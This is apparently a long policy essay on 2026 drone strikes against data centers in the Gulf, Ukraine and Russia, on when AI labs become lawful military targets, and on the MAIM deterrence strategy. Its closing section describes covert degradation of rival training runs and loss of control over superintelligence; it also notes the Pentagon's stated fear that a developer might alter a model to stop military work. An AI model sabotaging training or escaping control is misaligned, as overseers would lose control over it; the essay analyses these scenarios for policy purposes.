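On March 1, early in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed damage to the buildings and their power supply, and said that water from fire suppression caused further damage. Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank had intermittent failures in mobile and phone banking, according to Inverarity. Careem, the region's main taxi and delivery platform, was fully restored after 48 hours.

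The data centers took far longer to recover. SMEX, a digital rights group, records further Iranian attacks on Amazon's sites in Bahrain in March and April, and reports that Amazon expected full recovery to take months. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data held only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

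Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to highlight the sites' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but The Intercept reported that it was unclear whether these sites had military users and unknown whether the attacks hindered any army. Even if the stated aim is taken at face value, it was more to send a message than to gain a military advantage, which matters for whether the sites were lawful targets.

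On March 11 Tasnim, a quasi-official Iranian news agency, published a list of "enemy technology infrastructure" that named about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. Tasnim argued that American companies supplying technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets, and that the range of such targets grew as the conflict became an "infrastructure war". SMEX cites a Euronews report that most of the sites were chosen for their work on AI or their role in coordinating cloud services.

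The list was a threat, so it is poor evidence of later attacks. The Intercept knew of strikes only on Amazon's data centers. SMEX mentions damage to a Pure DC site in the Emirates but does not say what caused it. Pure DC, a British operator, then paused its investments in the region. Iran's security chief gave a more authoritative warning in October, saying that data centers and the subsea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

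Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus originally conceived at ten square miles. The Council on Foreign Relations says the project is now reportedly under review. This review is the clearest known response in the Gulf, and it is as much a business decision as a diplomatic one. SMEX and The Intercept report no objection from any Gulf government to the targeting of data centers, though governments may have objected without either outlet reporting it.

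### Reported American and Israeli strikes in Tehran

SMEX also relays civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It does not name the groups behind the reports, describe the damage or give an American or Israeli justification, so the evidence is much weaker than for the Gulf, where the buildings' owner confirmed what had happened. If the reports are right, neither side in that war treated data centers as off limits.

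### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites more often in mid-September. By October 8 it had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, some of them more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026).

The effects varied. On September 25 Russian forces damaged a Datagroup data center in a Kyiv office building, but the company kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day they hit a Cosmonova data center, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that internet access was disrupted for 100,000 households. On September 28 a drone struck an office building in Dnipro,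 but local officials did not say which companies occupied it, so the building may not have housed a data center.

Russia's Defense Ministry openly defended the campaign, saying the data centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces" (Meduza, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, 2026). It named two of its targets, Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, and said they had supplied Ukrainian troops with high-speed internet (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). It joked that the soldiers were getting a "digital detox".

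Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said instead that Russia wanted to interrupt warnings about incoming missiles and drones, according to Ракурс's *Россия ударила по дата-центрам, чтобы прервать уведомления о воздушных угрозах, заявил Сибига*. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, saw the strikes as a search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield. These explanations can all be partly true, since a telecom company's data center may serve soldiers, air-raid apps and households at once. The civilian outages are well documented, but the only evidence of military use is the attacker's own claim.

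In response, the Ukrainian prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, told the country to plan for the worst, saying that "all infrastructure is at risk" and would be until the war ended. Ukraine had already moved critical data to servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine hit five Russian data centers in eleven days, according to the dates in *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

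| Date | Operator and place | What is known of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga region | Partial shutdown |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Unclear; the site was reportedly under construction |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Unclear |

Yandex runs Russia's most popular search engine and much of the country's cloud computing. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that Yandex's statement on Telegram on the first day mentioned a power outage but not a drone strike. Russian state media, however, cited the company as saying that the Sasovo site had shut down after the attack. Outside monitors measured Yandex's connectivity at about 70 percent of normal. The company later confirmed damage at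 all three of its sites and reported no injuries at Sasovo or Vladimir.

It was unclear at first what Ukraine meant to hit at Sasovo. The data center occupies former premises of a machine-tool plant that supports defense firms and is under Western sanctions, and Meduza could not tell whether the drones were aimed at the data center or the plant. Strikes on two more Yandex sites within three days make it unlikely that the data center was hit by accident. President Volodymyr Zelensky also tied the attack to data centers that same evening. "We hit back. I can't give you all the details," he said in remarks quoted in Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). He described Ukraine's responses as "mirror-like" in remarks relayed by Kanchwala in *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (2026). Ukraine thus justified the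 attack as retaliation, and Zelensky did not argue in these remarks that Yandex's computers were helping the Russian army.

Yandex, which had rehearsed losing one data center, lost three in four days. The disruption affected banks, ride-hailing, online shops and Yandex's virtual assistant, Alisa. Arbitration courts reportedly postponed sessions. After the Vladimir strike, people in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia could not order taxis or use banking services, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026).

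Most services returned within weeks. On November 10 Yandex said it had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and that the rest was permanently lost. Udinmwen (2026), in *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration*, gives the exact loss as 2.84 percent and reports that the company changed its default backup settings. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the facilities at roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity and cites an estimate of up to six months to fully repair the buildings. Most experts in the Associated Press story expected repairs to take months, if not years. As of early December, Russia and Ukraine are not publicly known to have agreed to spare each other's data centers.

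### How other governments reacted

Rodion Miroshnik, an ambassador-at-large at Russia's Foreign Ministry, condemned the strikes, saying that Russian data centers were civilian infrastructure because they provided communications and services to residents. He called the attacks terrorist, according to Lenta.ru's *Атаки ВСУ на российские дата-центры назвали террористическими* (2026). His argument applied equally to the Ukrainian data centers whose destruction his government had celebrated two weeks earlier, since they provided the same services.

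Lithuania's prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius, suggested asking Zelensky to hit more Russian data centers, since this might help protect European elections from interference. BNS's *Andrius Kubilius* (2026) reports both this suggestion and the view of the European Union's defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, that Ukraine was wise to make Russia feel the war on its own territory. The commissioner was defending long-range strikes on the Russian economy in general and did not single out data centers.

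Little evidence supports Sinkevičius's argument. Zelensky had said that bot activity fell after the strikes, but researchers replied that the data showed not trolls but Yandex's web crawlers, which index pages for its search engine (Vivdych, *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers*, 2026). Lithuania's own crisis management center found no significant change in Russian disinformation aimed at the country (Lrytas, *NKVC*, 2026).

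President Trump was pressing Zelensky to stop striking Russian energy infrastructure and said on October 10 that Ukraine needed a new leader. He reportedly complained about the price of diesel, not about data centers.

### Whether any target was a frontier training site

None of the attacked sites is known to have been training a frontier model. Amazon's data centers provided general cloud services to the region, and the Ukrainian ones belonged mostly to telecom and hosting companies. Stargate UAE might one day have been used to train one, but Iran only threatened it.

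The Yandex sites come closest. Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI, and Vladimir housed the third. The most powerful, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but has since fallen below 100th. A machine with the 20 petaflops in Udinmwen's headline performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, one five-thousandth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. The comparison is rough because supercomputer rankings are based on slower, more precise arithmetic than AI training uses, but even after correcting for that, the threshold would be more than a hundred times higher.

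The strikes could nevertheless hurt Russian AI badly, because the machines use American Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Yandex has said little about the machines' condition. The Council on Foreign Relations expects almost no effect on the global race, because a Kremlin-aligned university puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. A norm limited to frontier training would have protected none of these places. The broader definition proposed earlier, which includes AI services the public relies on, would probably have covered Yandex because of Alisa.

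### What drone strikes show about a norm on hacking

The Council on Foreign Relations, Meduza and the Associated Press describe drones, fires and power cuts but mention no accompanying cyber operation. This is weak evidence that there was none, because an intruder who deleted files while a building burned would be hard to notice, and both sides had reason to keep quiet about it.

The strikes also happened between enemies who were already bombing each other's cities, so they are weak evidence of what the same governments would do to a foreign lab in peacetime. A drone attack on an American lab would probably start a war, whereas a hidden intrusion might bring only sanctions. A cyber norm is most useful against hidden intrusions in peacetime, and nothing that happened in 2026 tested that case. The agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear sites suggests that some restraint can survive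 a war, but no such agreement covered data centers in the Gulf or in Ukraine.

The attackers' explanations are more encouraging for a norm than their conduct. Iran and Russia both claimed that the data centers they attacked served an enemy's military, and Miroshnik complained that Russia's data centers did not serve a military purpose. All three statements imply that a purely civilian data center should be left alone. By the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, a government would have done more harm to a future rule by claiming the right to destroy civilian data centers as such. But the exception they relied on is very wide, since an army may rent space on almost any commercial cloud. Ukraine's appeal to retaliation is a separate problem, and Sinkevičius, whose country was not at war, did not require any military connection.

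The damage figures may not be a good guide to the harm from cyber sabotage. Drones wrecked buildings that will take months to repair, and most hackers could not cause that kind of damage. But Amazon's and Yandex's customers recovered mainly because the drones could not reach copies of their data stored elsewhere. An intruder with administrator access to a lab might delete the backup copies of its model weights too, so a cyberattack could cause a more permanent loss of weights than a drone strike.

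The outages in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia may be the most useful fact for a sponsor of the norm at the UN. Many member states without a frontier lab depend on data centers in a larger neighbor, and a cyberattack on those sites could disrupt their banking and taxi services, as the drones did.

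## How military contracts can cost labs and data centers their civilian protection

Iran and Russia both said that the data centers they struck served an enemy's military. If that was true, the strikes may have been lawful, because a civilian building loses its protection in war once it becomes a military objective. Frontier labs and cloud companies sell to armed forces, so an enemy could make the same claim about their buildings. The strength of that claim would depend less on the contract than on how the armed forces use the building.

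### The two-part test

The definition of a military objective comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but lawyers treat the definition as customary law that binds them anyway. First, the object must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Second, destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Any object that fails either test is civilian.

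A data center's civilian protection usually depends on what an army does there now (use) or will do there later (purpose). Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, says that storing intelligence, planning operations or running military AI would clearly be an effective contribution to military action, but storing the personnel files of government park rangers would not.

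According to the analysis, the first part of the test is fairly easy to meet, so much depends on the second, which requires a concrete military advantage. Just Security's July primer, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, rules out economic damage and general pressure to end a war as military advantages, so an army could not bomb an AI company just to frighten the enemy's investors. An army must also judge each object separately, so it cannot treat a country's whole AI industry as one target. A building becomes civilian again once its military use has ended and there is no good reason to expect more.

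The United States reads the first part more broadly than most states do, to include objects that help an enemy sustain a war. The standard example is oil whose export pays for weapons. Most states and commentators reject this reading because almost any productive business would qualify. The reading is also awkward for a country with very large AI companies, since an enemy could say that their taxes pay for American missiles.

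Specialists disagree about whether backups reduce the military advantage of destroying a server. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that the attack may bring no real advantage if the same data is stored elsewhere. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) says the attacker must assess the advantage without regard to backups. The March Just Security analysis takes a middle position, that the advantage is still definite but smaller, so it justifies less harm to civilians. This seems the most workable view, because an attacker can rarely know how many copies exist.

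### Why a contract or past training is not enough

According to the March analysis, a facility is a lawful target only if it serves the military itself, whatever contracts its owner has signed. Amazon's work for the Pentagon therefore did not make its data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates lawful targets. The United States requires cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country, unless the servers are on Defense Department premises or an official authorizes an exception. The American military was therefore less likely to be using those sites, though other armed forces could have been.

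A computing cluster does not lose its civilian protection just because it trained a model that an army now uses. The finished model runs on other machines, so wrecking the cluster would not stop them. The cluster can lose its protection if it still updates the army's model or is due to train that model's replacement.

Planned use causes more disagreement. The July primer requires evidence good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the army will use the object. It illustrates this with Ukraine's strikes that month on two warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones. A warehouse that regularly sent such parts to the army would qualify as a target, but one that stocked ordinary electronics the army might someday buy would not. By the same reasoning, a data center does not become a target just because an army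 could rent its chips.

Alcala and Nasu would accept weaker evidence. They think a contract for military use can be enough to show what an enemy intends, and that unusually powerful computers could qualify as targets because an army might need them for battlefield simulations. They base this on states' long history of treating refineries and similar infrastructure as targets because of their military potential. But they warn against presuming that any data center is a target, and accept that a powerful computer may not qualify if the army has several alternatives.

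A military contract is evidence of how a data center will be used. An order to install a targeting system in a named building next week should convince any commander that the building is a military target. But many cloud contracts let an army buy computing in several places, and such a contract is weak evidence about any one of them. If a site's computing power could make up for weak evidence, an enemy could list nearly every frontier training cluster as a target on the first day of a war. The primer's standard is therefore the better one for a norm.

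### An office, a set of weights and two kinds of data center

Suppose a lab's home country is at war, and its army uses the lab's model to find targets in satellite images. The table applies the primer's standard to four of the lab's assets.

| Asset | Probably civilian if | Probably a military objective if |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Staff sell subscriptions and manage the army's account | Engineers there operate or adapt the army's system during the war |
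| Server holding the weights | It serves only civilian customers | The army's system runs from it |
| Training cluster | It trains a general model with no firm military plan | It updates the army's model or trains a scheduled replacement |
| Shared inference site | The army's requests go elsewhere | The army's requests run there |

Two servers with identical weights can differ in whether they have civilian protection. Destroying the lab's copy would do little to weaken an army that already has its own, unless the army depends on the lab for repairs and updates.

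The training cluster is the hardest case because a lab usually trains one general model for everyone. The army may well adopt the next version, as banks and schools will, but that expectation alone is too vague to remove the cluster's civilian protection. A signed schedule for delivering the model to the army's targeting unit would be much stronger evidence of intended military use. Even then, the enemy would have to show that stopping the training run offered a real military advantage, which is difficult if the model is months from completion and the army already has one that works.

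Civilian engineers working inside a military objective keep their own protection, and an attacker must take harm to them into account. They lose that protection only while they directly participate in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses to define direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military or protected people and property, must cause that harm directly, and must be designed to help one side against the other. Fixing a billing fault meets none of these conditions. Adjusting a model to select targets for that night's strikes might meet all three, and Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy could argue that anyone who refines a targeting model is directly participating.

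### Doubt, proportionality and precautions

An attacker has to establish that a building is a military target before attacking it. Under the prevailing view, a building counts as civilian in case of doubt, and the Pentagon's manual contains a similar presumption. Iranian state television said the Gulf strikes were meant "to identify" the data centers' role in supporting the enemy, but that role should have been established before the strikes. Some uncertainty is unavoidable in war, and how much the law allows depends on the value of the target and how many civilians a mistake would hurt.

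Lawyers have reached different conclusions about those strikes. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called them likely war crimes. According to the March analysis, they were unlawful if no army was using the sites or almost certain to use them, but there was too little public information to judge definitively. The second conclusion is more careful, and it shows how hard the law is to enforce when only the cloud company and its customers know what runs in a building.

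Additional Protocol I, which both Russia and Ukraine have joined, bars reprisals against civilian objects. Each data center Ukraine struck therefore had to qualify as a military objective in its own right, and Zelensky's description of the strikes as "mirror-like" gives them no legal basis.

Even a military objective may be unlawful to attack. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker must not proceed if it expects civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive compared with the military advantage. It must also take all feasible precautions, such as choosing another weapon, target or time of day.

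The law gives little weight to much of what people lose when a data center fails. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group led by Vili Lehdonvirta of Aalto University and Oxford, reports that the outages at Yandex affected airport websites and glucose monitors as well as taxi apps. The inconvenience of a missed taxi does not count, but injury to a diabetic whose monitor had stopped would, provided the attacker could have foreseen it. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of service with no physical consequences ever counts. Attackers will also seldom know which services a data center hosts, because cloud companies keep that confidential.

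### Two views of a building that serves both sides of society

A dual-use object serves both civilian and military purposes. The term has no legal force, because an object that meets the legal test for a military objective is one however many civilians use it. Most lawyers treat a whole building as a military objective even if the army occupies only part of it. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must take account of the civilian equipment inside.

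According to the March analysis, the United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not weigh damage to the civilian parts of a military target, at least when it cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. The ICRC, the best-known supporter of the opposing view, holds that destroying the civilian parts is harm the attacker must weigh and try to avoid.

Suppose a building holds 5,000 servers, and 100 of them run an army's targeting system. The other 4,900 hold university research, shop accounts and copies of hospital records. The enemy plans to burn the building down at night, when it is empty. The hospitals have working backups, no other building is close, and the army could move its system elsewhere within a day.

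The strike is probably lawful under the American and Israeli view, because the attacker expects no injuries and the loss of the 4,900 civilian servers does not count as civilian harm. The ICRC's view includes that loss, and destroying the servers to interrupt a targeting system for one day could well be excessive. The attacker would also have to consider a less destructive method, such as breaking in through the network and disabling only the army's servers.

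The strike might be lawful under both views if the army had no other computers and would lose its targeting system for months. Both would require the attacker to count patients' deaths if the hospitals had no backups and those deaths were likely. The choice between the views therefore matters most when an attack would destroy a lot of civilian property without hurting anyone, as attacks on data centers often do.

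### When a cyber operation is an attack

The law of war defines "attack" more narrowly than ordinary speech, in which deleting a lab's weights would count as one. The test for military objectives, the proportionality rule and most precautions apply to attacks as the law defines them. The Tallinn Manual limits the term to cyber operations reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Under that definition, burning out a data center's cooling pumps is an attack, but locking its operators out for a weekend may not be. The ICRC would also include operations that disable a system without damaging it.

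Deleting or altering files is harder to classify because, as CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes, lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object". The traditional argument is that an object is something one can see and touch, so wiping a disk without breaking it damages nothing. Others argue that civilians may suffer more from losing their records than from losing the machines. The Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* (2024) counts more than 15 types of data-destroying malware that Russian attackers had used in the war against Ukraine. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court refers to attacks on "objects" without defining the term.

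If data does not count as an object, an enemy could erase a purely civilian lab's weights in wartime without breaking the ban on attacking civilian objects. The lab would already have little protection against hackers, so signing a military contract would mainly put its protection against bombs at risk. If data does count as an object, the civilian weights are protected, but an army's copy can be a lawful target in itself. UNIDIR points out that an attacker might then bomb a building to destroy the data inside it.

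The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper for the UN's Global Mechanism, asks states to discuss the legal limits on cyber operations that cause no physical damage. The ICRC considers disabling services and deleting data to be among the most important digital threats to civilians in war. A norm could help because states can promise to spare civilian model weights without agreeing on whether weights count as an "object" under the laws of war.

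### The Pentagon's cloud program and the labs' agreements

The Pentagon buys commercial computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a program meant to provide "mission-critical cloud capabilities". Israel also uses commercial clouds and has said their advanced AI capabilities made its operations more effective. Its signals intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft data centers in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI model through the same cloud service, until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in autumn 2025.

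The Dutch example shows how a military contract can put a data center at risk even in a country that is not at war. UNIDIR warns that an army may feel compelled to strike a data center in a neutral country to cut off its enemy's computing. Such a strike would raise further legal problems, because meeting the test for military objectives does not by itself permit an attack on neutral territory.

The public record is fuller on Anthropic than on any other frontier lab. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) dates a $200 million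 contract to July 2025.

Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses of Claude, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26, one day before Hegseth's deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands.

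Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful, writing that the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic was inconsistent with a "genuine fear" of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse argued on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). No decision is publicly known as of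 early December.

The procurement dispute also bears on targeting. Anthropic's two restrictions would not have kept a building civilian, because intelligence analysis and planning can contribute to military operations without involving autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Ending a contract also does not immediately end military use. Reports suggest that the American military was still using Claude in its war against Iran after Hegseth had announced the break. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it referred to "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An enemy could quote that phrase as evidence of a contribution to military action.

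It would still be poor evidence against any particular building. The court did not say where the military's copies of Claude run, and press accounts of the contracts don't give a location either. Terms that permit any lawful use make an enemy's suspicion more reasonable, but the enemy still has to link the military work to a specific building.

### Moving military work to separate buildings

In war, the law also requires the side that might be attacked to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. In the past this mainly meant keeping barracks and depots away from towns. *Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) applied the duty to digital infrastructure. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) adds that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk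 to civilians once a war begins. A government cannot build a separate data center for military work as soon as a war starts, so it has to plan for one years ahead.

An army could avoid using any data center that serves civilians. South Korea has a dedicated defense data center, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. An army that needs a commercial cloud can ask for separate buildings or the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it has to share, it can at least avoid buildings that host hospital or banking systems. The ICRC asks states to separate military from civilian infrastructure, physically or technically, as far as feasible.

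The word "feasible" gives governments wide discretion, since they may take the success of their military operations into account. Israel argues that state-owned data centers alone could not give it the chips and storage it needs. Hickey and colleagues doubt that many technology companies can currently separate military and civilian work, especially when an army buys the same product as everyone else. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty ever requires strict physical separation.

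Software barriers between customers cost less than separate buildings, but they give no protection against a missile. They may help against a cyber operation, because an intruder who can identify the army's part of the system has less reason to damage the rest. Separate buildings help against both kinds of attack, though less if they share power and cooling. If an army moved into one hall of the three-hall campus described earlier, the other two would remain civilian. But the shared cooling plant might become a military objective because it keeps the army's servers running, and losing it would stop all three halls.

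Frontier labs can separate military from civilian work much more easily for inference than for training. A lab can install a finished model in a military building for the army to run there, but few governments could afford a second frontier training run of their own. Each additional copy of the weights also gives attackers another target. But a copy on a military network with no outside connection may be more secure than the lab's own, so the added risk is a reason to limit the number of sites rather than to keep military and civilian work on shared ones.

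Spreading civilian services across countries reduces the harm if efforts to separate them from military systems fail. Ukraine did this in 2022, while Russia's policies and Western sanctions concentrated Russian systems at home. DIESL concludes that Russia is more exposed than Ukraine. Moving military systems abroad is risky, since it could make the host country's data centers targets.

### Marking and disclosure

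The red cross marks hospitals and ambulances that an army must not attack, and the ICRC is developing a digital version. An internet standards body set up a working group for it in July 2025, and a prototype deployment was announced in July 2026. The digital emblem is for medical services and certain humanitarian organizations, so AI labs do not qualify. Hickey and colleagues doubt that it will solve the problem of shared infrastructure. It could identify a hospital's systems inside a data center, which would at least make it harder for an attacker to claim that harm to patients was unforeseeable.

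Cloud companies could also label military workloads within their own systems, which would help them keep such work out of certain buildings. But an enemy could not see the labels, and an army would object to publishing them because they would show which servers to attack.

Hickey and colleagues suggest that companies publicize the civilian nature of their sites and describe who would suffer from an attack. An attacker who has read that a building supports dialysis clinics can't claim it didn't know patients would be harmed. But a less scrupulous enemy would learn where an attack hurts most. Companies also have to tell the truth, because if one lab calls a site civilian while an army secretly uses it, enemies will have reason to disbelieve every other lab.

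### Wording for wartime

SMEX argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all, and asks governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. Though simple, a blanket exemption would let an army shelter its targeting systems behind civilian servers, and its enemy would soon stop respecting the rule. The norm should instead make the existing test for lawful targets harder to apply too broadly.

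The sabotage clause proposed earlier also needs a wartime exception for military objectives. It bans cyber operations that disable a protected facility, even in war. An army that obeyed it could not hack the 100 military servers in the example above, but the law might still let it burn the building down, which is more destructive. The ban on poisoning civilian models can stay in force during war, because a hidden function in a shared model would harm users far from the fighting.

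In peacetime, a military contract should make no difference. No armed conflict exists, so nothing is a lawful target under the law of war, and if a contract removed a lab from the norm's protection, few frontier labs would be left to protect. The United States and Israel may resist a promise to count civilian servers. They could accept it as policy, without conceding that the law requires it. A clause might read (the wording is the author's illustration):

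> In peacetime, this text protects a facility even if it has a military contract. In armed conflict, the ban on sabotage does not apply to a military objective. States should treat an AI facility as civilian unless reliable information shows that armed forces use it, or will use it, for military action. A contract, spare computing capacity or having trained a model in the past is not enough. An attacking State should count harm to civilian equipment, data and services, and should prefer a limited cyber operation to a physical attack if it would achieve the same result with less harm. States should run military AI in separate buildings, with separate power and cooling, as far as feasible. Nothing in this text permits an attack that the law of war forbids.

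## The opposing strategy of deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

In peacetime, the clause above protects a frontier lab even if it has a military contract, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would allow a rival state to sabotage that lab if the lab's next model threatened to become too powerful. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, proposed the strategy in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and they expect this threat to deter such bids.

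The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower attacked because the other could still destroy it in return.

### The argument, premise by premise

MAIM is based on the premise that a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten a state's survival. A rival that controlled one might use it to design overwhelming weapons or disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of AI research and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close.

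For the argument to work, governments only have to believe this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that the fear could become important to security officials even if nobody knows whether such an advantage is technically possible. The evidence of what governments believe now is mixed. According to Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, which is a narrower fear than total defeat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND strategist Michael Mazarr reads most reports as showing that Chinese experts see a gradual competition with no disaster approaching.

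The second premise is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, notes that frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most labs have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses soon would take so much time and effort that a lab could fall behind its competitors. The estimates that put leading labs at or just below SL3 support the claim about lax security. But breaking into one lab is much easier than crippling a whole country's AI industry.

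Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude from these premises that a state that sees an AI project as a threat to its survival will disable the project if it can. They then argue that governments foresee this and therefore hold back from racing to superintelligence.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough odds for a scenario in which the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and, if they would, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three conditions hold.

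These estimates are one researcher's judgments. The first two steps have a 42 percent chance of both happening, which leaves a 17 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. On these numbers, MAIM produces a dangerous confrontation in two cases for every three in which it works as intended.

### The escalation ladder and the stabilizers

Under MAIM, states would sabotage rival AI projects in stages, called an escalation ladder. A state would begin with covert operations that degrade a rival's training runs. If the rival continued, the state could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert operations gives the rival a chance to stop and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

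The ladder is meant for both sides. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, considers how the United States might respond if China took the lead and came close to automating AI research.

The proposed strategy also includes several measures to make the standoff more stable. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they consider intolerable. Companies would build large data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill few civilians. States would open their projects to some inspection and learn to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary use, which would reduce the risk of wrecking a data center that only runs consumer services. States would also avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a race.

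Building data centers in remote places and sparing consumer services from sabotage would protect many of the same people as the norm. But both measures depend on distinguishing computers used for training from those that serve users. This is hard to do from outside, because a company can train a new model in one hall of a campus and answer hospitals' requests in another.

### Where MAIM contradicts the norm

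| Subject | Under MAIM | Under the clauses proposed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Degrading a rival's training run | An early warning step | A breach, even if the operation fails |
| Preparing cyberattacks | States should build more capacity | No planted disruptive code and no hidden access to power or cooling controls |
| A lab's defenses | Should leave the project vulnerable | May be as strong as the lab can make them |
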